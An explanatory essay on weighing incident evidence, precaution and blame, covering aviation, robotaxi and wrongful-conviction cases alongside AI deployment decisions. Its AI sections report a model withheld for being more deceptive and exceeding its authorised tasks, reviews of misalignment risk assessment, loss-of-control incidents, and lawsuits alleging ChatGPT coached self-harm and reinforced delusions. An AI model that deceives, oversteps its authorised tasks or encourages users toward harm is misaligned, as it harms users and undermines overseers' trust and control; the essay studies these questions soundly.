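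The early stage may also be easier than what follows. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo began with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads form a grid and the weather is predictable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A stage of a few days can reveal common faults but cannot provide much data on rare ones, and chosen organisations are less likely than the public to misuse the model.

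### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had led a new software system, MCAS, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for regaining control, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

An FAA risk analysis completed on December 3 projected 15.4 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts the projected deaths at over 2,900. Both accounts give a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but the committee gives a lifetime of 30 years and the newspaper about 45. The two lifetimes would be compatible if each plane flew for 30 years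 and Boeing delivered the fleet over 15 years.

The projection is a weaker case for grounding the planes than it sounds, because it assumed that the flaw would remain for decades. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so its decision concerned about seven months and a much smaller fleet. If the risk is the same for every plane in every year, 15.4 accidents come to about 1 per 9,400 plane-years. A fleet averaging 400 planes would then have about a 1 in 40 chance of a fatal crash before July, and the average loss from waiting would be about 5 lives. According to FlightGlobal, Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, said the agency had used the analysis to decide how quickly to require a fix.

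The weak point was the assumption that only 1 in 100 flight crews would fail to respond correctly. The House Transportation Committee considered this far too optimistic. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, a delay that could have been fatal in flight. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

The decision should account for the range of values an uncertain assumption could take. Suppose the FAA had been 80% confident in the 1 in 100 failure rate and had given a 20% chance to a rate of 1 in 4. The expected number of crashes before July would rise from 0.025 to about 0.14, and the expected deaths from 5 to about 27. More than four-fifths of that risk comes from the 1 in 4 rate, which a calculation using only the best guess would leave out. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment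 Methodology* (2022) reviewed the FAA's method and recommended, among other changes, better treatment of uncertainty in these decisions. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the reviewers, according to The Columbian.

The FAA also had options between grounding the fleet and leaving it alone, such as halting deliveries. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX planes in the five months after the crash, bringing the fleet to 387. If it delivered them at a steady pace, halting deliveries would have reduced flying in that period by roughly a quarter.

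On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA ran a new analysis on March 12 and grounded the planes the next day. Under the December assumptions, the chance of a crash by March 10 was about 1%. With the 80/20 split above, the second crash would have raised the probability of the higher failure rate from 20% to about 83%.

The FAA's December decision is better criticized for relying on an untested assumption about pilots, which a simulator study could have checked within weeks, than for the second crash, which alone does not prove the decision wrong. In May 2019, the FAA defended its response before Congress as "data-driven" and cited one passenger death in over 90 million US airline flights in ten years (FAA, 2019). That record covered many kinds of aircraft, so it was little help in judging a new system on one of them.

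### Cruise's suspension

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck and then dragged her. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver.

A single crash could not have shown that Cruise's crash rate was too high. But the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for the suspension, including that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the crash. Cruise disputed this and said it had shared its video promptly.

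If the DMV was right, the misrepresentation was probably stronger evidence than the crash. Suppose a regulator put the probability of a flawed policy at 10% before the crash, and the crash doubled the odds. The probability would then be 18%. If companies with flawed policies are five times as likely as others to withhold information, it rises to 53%. Withholding also makes waiting for more data less useful, because the regulator depends on the company to report future crashes.

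The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise how to apply to get its permits back and let it continue testing with a safety driver. Engineers could keep learning while a human was there to prevent crashes. The DMV's statement does not include a crash rate or a comparison with human drivers. Other companies could learn from the statement that they must be candid, but not how many crashes would put their permits at risk.

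### When one event could outweigh all the others

For catastrophic harms, the risk that justifies action can be too small to measure from any incident record. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as 100,000 of the company's incidents, and a pause would do as much harm each year as one incident. The pause is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000. By the rule for clean records, the company would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a risk that small.

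The decision then depends on evidence from tests, engineering arguments and expert judgment. If one expert puts the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, a regulator following the rule would pause on the first estimate and continue on the second, and could not tell from any incident record which expert is right.

#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In October, the evaluation group METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of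 Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An assessment is weak evidence if it would probably give the same answer whether the model is safe or dangerous. Suppose the company's methods would rate 90% of safe models as low-risk, but also 60% of dangerous ones. If the probability that a model is dangerous was 5% before the assessment, a low-risk rating would reduce it only to 3.4%.

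A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities also has to be established again for each new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two relevant limitations: models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

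Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A regulator could reasonably use the review to allow the July models to stay deployed, but not to approve their successors.

#### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Saachi Jain, a safety leader at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

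OpenAI did not need any incidents among users to make this decision. Holding back a new model also loses much less value than withdrawing one already in use, because customers still have the old model. If the new model is 10% more valuable than its predecessor, delaying it loses roughly a tenth as much value as taking away both. The probability of a flaw needed to justify acting then falls by the same factor, for example from 50% to 5%.

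OpenAI had already slowed the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This shifted the burden of proof to showing that the model was safe. OpenAI says it later added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. Such tests can miss some problems, and they can also hold back a model that would have been safe in use.

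### Precaution or evidence of harm

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and other writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) argue for acting before any catastrophe. They expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build AI much smarter than people. If they are right, a regulator who waits for incident data may never get the chance to use it. A pause, by contrast, is reversible, and researchers can keep working on safety during it.

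Critics of this approach can point to the benefits lost during a pause. If regulators had required 275 million clean miles before allowing any robotaxis, Waymo's passengers would have travelled those miles with more dangerous human drivers. There is also no agreed way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure for governments but personally put the risk at more than 50%.

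Past incidents do not settle whether to continue, restrict or stop deployment, because people disagree about what caused them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that the safety community has largely seen the Hugging Face breach and similar events as a crisis of alignment. If the main problem is weak security, stricter isolation may be enough, and a full pause would be far more disruptive than necessary. But isolation would only delay further incidents if the problem is the models' goals.

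If a rival will release an equally dangerous model three months later, a company that pauses alone averts only about three months of risk, unless it uses the time to develop safeguards that others adopt. Amodei argues that a company has more influence over industry standards if it stays at the frontier. Competition is a reason for regulators to apply a rule to all developers at once, but a weak reason for any one company to ignore its own test results. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

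The burden of proof should depend on whether people can recover from the harm. For crashes, data leaks and other harms that are limited and repeated, a regulator can let a system operate until the expected avoidable harm outweighs the downsides of intervening. For irreversible harms, the developer should have to provide evidence of safety before release. The regulator should then state in advance which results would be good enough, because otherwise a temporary pause could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one.

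No regulator could yet write that list of results with much confidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only show that training taught a model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop better standards. Until they do, a regulator who approves a powerful model relies largely on the developer's judgment, and should approve only that model and only for a short period.

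## Assigning blame after an incident

Blame for an incident depends on whether the people responsible acted reasonably given what they knew at the time. A count of incidents is weak evidence of whether their policy is flawed, and even weaker evidence of whether they acted reasonably. The decision to keep a system running depends instead on what will probably happen next.

Suppose 60% of careless companies end up with a flawed policy, as do 20% of careful ones, because nobody can foresee every risk. A careless company would then have about a 10.8% chance of exactly 5 incidents in a year, and a careful one about a 6.0% chance. Seeing 5 incidents multiplies the odds that the policy is flawed by 4.3, but the odds that the company was careless by only 1.8. Even proof that the policy was flawed would only triple the odds of carelessness.

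### How outcomes distort judgment

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested this on students in five experiments. One case described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Students read one version in which the man survived and another in which he died, spaced well apart in a list of 15 cases. They rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician took the same risk.

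| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Average advantage of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points and 3.4 points |
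| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | More willing after a win, less willing after a loss |

In the fifth experiment, the bias favoured the worse decision maker. Participants imagined another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. In one pair of scenarios, the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched, winning both times in one scenario and losing both times in the other. The loser had decided better, because the winner switched after drawing a red card, which suggests that the mystery deck has more red cards than black. Yet 13 participants became more willing to let the winner choose for them again and 1 became less willing, while 3 became more willing to let the loser choose and 12 became less willing.

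Knowing about the bias does not remove it. After the first experiment, the researchers asked eight students whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no, but they had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. The original sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated the first experiment with 692 people.

The third experiment also found a bias against caution. Students rated a decision to turn down a gamble 5 points lower if they learned the gamble would have paid off. A company that delays a model could face the same criticism if a rival releases a similar one without trouble.

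Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is useful evidence when evaluators know little about what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead them. For example, when a company withholds its test results, a court has little evidence besides the outcome.

Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. He told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred, then asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as others who did not know it would. They still gave that outcome a higher probability than people who had not been told, even when the report was false, and were largely unaware of the effect. This hindsight bias can make a court think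 that a company should have foreseen an incident. Outcome bias can then make the company's decision look worse, even if everyone agrees on how likely the incident was.

### When coincidence seems impossible

The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that a defendant is unlikely to be innocent because the evidence would be unlikely if they were. People make the same error when they read a P value as the probability that a policy is sound.

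The error is largest when guilt is rare. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, guidance for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) put the prior odds that a particular medical worker is a serial killer at around one in millions. Suppose the odds are 1 to 2 million, and a cluster of deaths is a million times more likely with a murderer on the ward than without one. The posterior odds of murder are then 1 to 2, so coincidence is still twice as likely.

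#### The case of Lucia de Berk

In 2003, a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison for murdering four patients and trying to murder three others. The next year, an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts. She first came under suspicion because of the number of deaths and resuscitations during her shifts. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the data used by the court's statistical adviser, the law psychologist Henk Elffers.

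| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 1,734 | 201 | 27 | 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift was equally likely to have an incident. The chance that all 8 incidents at the children's hospital would then fall in de Berk's shifts is about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them could have come under suspicion. That gives about 1 in 335,000. On the other two wards, the chances of at least as many incidents falling in her shifts as actually did are about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14. Elffers multiplied the three figures to get 1 in 342 million.

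Multiplying the probabilities from each ward was wrong, because the product shrinks with every ward a nurse works on. A nurse with a typical record might have a 1 in 2 chance on each ward of seeing at least as many incidents as they did, and after ten wards the product would be about 1 in 1,000. When Gill and colleagues pooled the three wards instead, the chance was 1 in 3.8 million.

They then dropped the assumption that all nurses have the same incident rate. Nurses work different shifts and differ in how readily they call a doctor, which is how an event becomes an incident. At the average rate, de Berk would have had 3.13 incidents in 201 shifts. If nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution, a special case of the gamma distribution, the chance of 14 or more is:

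(3.13 / (1 + 3.13))^14 = 0.021, or about 1 in 49

This result depends heavily on how much rates differ between nurses, which nobody had measured. The exponential distribution implies a two-thirds chance that one of two randomly chosen nurses has at least twice the other's rate. If rates varied half as much, the result would be about 1 in 700, which is still about 5,000 times higher than the probability from pooling the wards.

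The data were also unreliable. Investigators relied largely on staff members' memories and discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious because she had been present, so the link between her shifts and suspicious incidents was partly circular. If the children's hospital had missed only four incidents outside her shifts, the chance for that ward would be about 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 9 million.

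The appeal judges wrote that a calculation of probability played "no part at all" in their verdict, but Gill and colleagues argue that the verdict still rested on an intuition that so many incidents could not be chance. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010 after new medical evidence and doubts about the statistics. Green and colleagues put the chance that so many deaths would occur by coincidence at perhaps as high as 1 in 25.

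#### What the Royal Statistical Society recommends

A cluster of deaths can have causes other than chance or murder. Green and colleagues describe an English neonatal ward where deaths rose on the date the hospital changed its milk formula supplier. They recommend that a panel independent of both the suspect and the hospital look for such causes, because managers may find it easier to blame one "bad apple" than their own staffing decisions. An AI developer that blames one engineer or one customer for an incident has the same conflict of interest.

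The guidance also asks experts to report an effect's size as well as its P value, and to explain what the P value does not mean. Most importantly, investigators should look for other evidence. A cluster of deaths first drew attention to the English doctor Harold Shipman, but the case against him included altered wills, falsified medical records and evidence of lethal doses. If a thorough search finds no such evidence where it would be expected, that counts in the suspect's favour.

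### When an investigation outweighs the count

Suppose an investigation of the company with 5 incidents finds that staff skipped a required safety check, and that this happens under 80% of flawed policies and 10% of sound ones. The finding multiplies the odds of a flawed policy by 8, almost twice the factor from the 5 incidents. Three more incidents in the same year would raise the odds by the same amount.

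| Evidence | Effect on the odds of a flaw | Probability of a flaw, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 incidents | Multiplied by 4.3 | 32% |
| Skipped check | Multiplied by 8 | 47% |
| 5 incidents and a skipped check | Multiplied by 35 | 79% |
| 5 incidents, but staff did the check | Multiplied by 0.96 | 10% |

The last row shows that an investigation can also help clear a company. Staff do the check under 20% of flawed policies and 90% of sound ones, so finding that they did it almost offsets the bad year's evidence against the policy.

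These figures apply only if investigators decided to look for that check before they began. Suppose there are 20 checks, and staff under a sound policy have a 10% chance of skipping each one. Investigators who search all 20 for a skipped check will find at least one under 88% of sound policies. Even if they always found one under flawed policies, finding one would multiply the odds that the policy was flawed by only 1.14. Investigators who know that people were harmed will probably also search harder and interpret ambiguous records less generously.

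#### Blind review against comparison cases

One remedy is to have reviewers judge the company's decisions without knowing what followed. For medical cases, Green and colleagues recommend that a lead investigator know the whole case while specialists see only what they need. A pathologist, for example, would decide whether a death was suspicious before learning whether the suspect had been on duty. They cite research in which fingerprint examiners were less likely to declare a match after hearing that the suspect had a solid alibi.

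Someone investigating an AI incident could give reviewers the release documents for 20 comparable decisions, with company names and everything after the release date removed. One set would come from the company with 5 incidents and the rest from releases without known problems. If that company's decision was no worse than the others, the reviewers would have only a 5% chance of ranking it worst. If they also find skipped checks in half of the comparison cases, a skipped check is much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

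Blinding is hard when only a few companies make similar systems, because reviewers may recognise the case. The investigator can then use the company's earlier releases for comparison, though these will not reveal a fault they all share. Some forensic pathologists also object to blinding, arguing that any detail of a case might be relevant to their judgment. That is a good reason to let an informed investigator work out what caused the harm, but a weaker reason to let the same person judge whether the decision was reasonable.

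### Uber's fatal test-car crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely.

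The human operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

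A count of earlier crashes would have given little warning, and their details would not have shown that Uber's software could not anticipate someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Other vehicles had hit the test car in 33 of these, and a pedestrian had vandalised a stopped car in two more. The test car had hit something in only two, a bent post and a parked car, and an operator was steering when it hit the parked car.

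The investigation's best evidence about Uber concerns what the company knew before the crash. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they saw such people routinely, but the software did not account for them. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In late 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

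After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph at impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat, but it tests an option Uber had at the time. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software also prevented the crash. That is much weaker evidence of blame, because Uber wrote this version after learning what had gone wrong.

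The NTSB also concluded that Uber had an "inadequate safety culture". The company had no safety division or formal safety plan for its test programme, and anyone could have checked this before the crash. Blind comparison could help show whether these gaps made Uber worse than other developers of the time.

The company can still be at fault when the operator is to blame. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. A safety policy that depends on one person staying alert for hours has to allow for such lapses.

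### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida's suit in June and dozens of private ones, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves and others, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also say these risks were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

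Some users of a widely used chatbot will die by suicide soon after using it, even if it had nothing to do with their deaths. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. About 10,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If one in seven users opens it on any given day, more than 1,400 of those deaths would happen on a day when the person had used it.

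The total number of deaths cannot show that the chatbot is harmless either. If the chatbot contributed to 100 additional deaths a year, the total would rise by 1%, which is no more than the usual chance variation from year to year, so the increase could go unnoticed.

The evidence therefore has to come from the conversations and the company's decisions. A transcript can show whether the chatbot encouraged someone to die or discouraged them from seeking help. But lawsuits feature the worst conversations, so reviewers also need transcripts from other users in similar distress, which they could rate without knowing who later died. If harmful replies were much more common before deaths, that would suggest they contributed, although people at greater risk may also be more likely to draw out such replies. If harmful replies were common both among users who died and those who didn't, the product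 could still be unsafe, but the replies would be weaker evidence about what caused any one death.

Company documents are relevant to the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. That allegation depends on what OpenAI knew and said, so the states may be able to prove it without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections in August 2026, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. The new version shows that stronger protections were possible by August, but it doesn't prove that the old ones were unreasonable, since the company may have learned about the risk in the meantime. A court would have to decide when OpenAI had enough information to justify the stronger protections.

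### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to judge its decisions. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so nobody has to decide whether its policy was flawed or it was merely unlucky.

Suppose each incident does $10 million of harm. The table shows what the company would pay in an average year.

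| Rule | Sound policy (2 incidents) | Flawed policy (4 incidents) | Saving from fixing a flawed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Negligence, if courts are always right | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Negligence, if courts find fault in 50% of cases under a flawed policy and 40% under a sound one | $8 million | $20 million | $12 million |

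Fixing the policy prevents $20 million of harm a year, and under strict liability the company saves the same amount. It therefore has a reason to make any fix that costs less than the harm the fix prevents, even if no regulator can tell from the record that the policy is flawed. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive if courts judge perfectly, but much of that incentive disappears if hindsight leads them to blame careful companies almost as often as careless ones.

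Even under strict liability, a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, unless the law requires enough insurance. A company may also withdraw a useful product if it has to pay for all the harm while other people get most of the benefits. In many legal systems, strict liability for products applies only if the product was defective, so part of the argument about fault remains.

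Even strict liability requires proof that the product caused the harm. This is usually easy to prove when a robotaxi hits someone, so strict liability suits such crashes well. It helps much less with deaths among chatbot users, where the main dispute may be whether the chatbot contributed at all.

### Punishment and the supply of reports

Punishing companies for incidents encourages them to prevent incidents, but also to hide them. If a company reports 60% of its incidents, detecting a doubled rate takes about 7.5 years. If fear of punishment cuts reporting to 30%, detection takes about 15 years. Recorded incidents would also halve, so the punishment would appear to have worked.

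Uber's test programme had this problem on a small scale. It encouraged operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but its rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a car. It also rarely checked the cameras that filmed operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of her before the crash.

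The NTSB avoids the conflict by leaving punishment to others. It does not assign blame, and US law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Witnesses and companies therefore have less to fear from speaking openly. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

Investigators should not use an honest incident report against the person who made it, but courts should still be able to punish a company for ignoring known dangers if other evidence proves it. If reporting an incident gave full protection, a company could skip safety checks to save money and escape any penalty by admitting it afterwards.

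Hiding an incident should carry a much higher penalty than reporting it. If regulators discover one in five hidden incidents, a company that looks only at costs will report an incident only if the penalty for hiding it is more than five times what reporting would cost. If each reported incident leads to $10 million in damages, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed $50 million. If regulators found half of all hidden incidents, for example through audits and whistleblower protection, a penalty just over $20 million would be enough.
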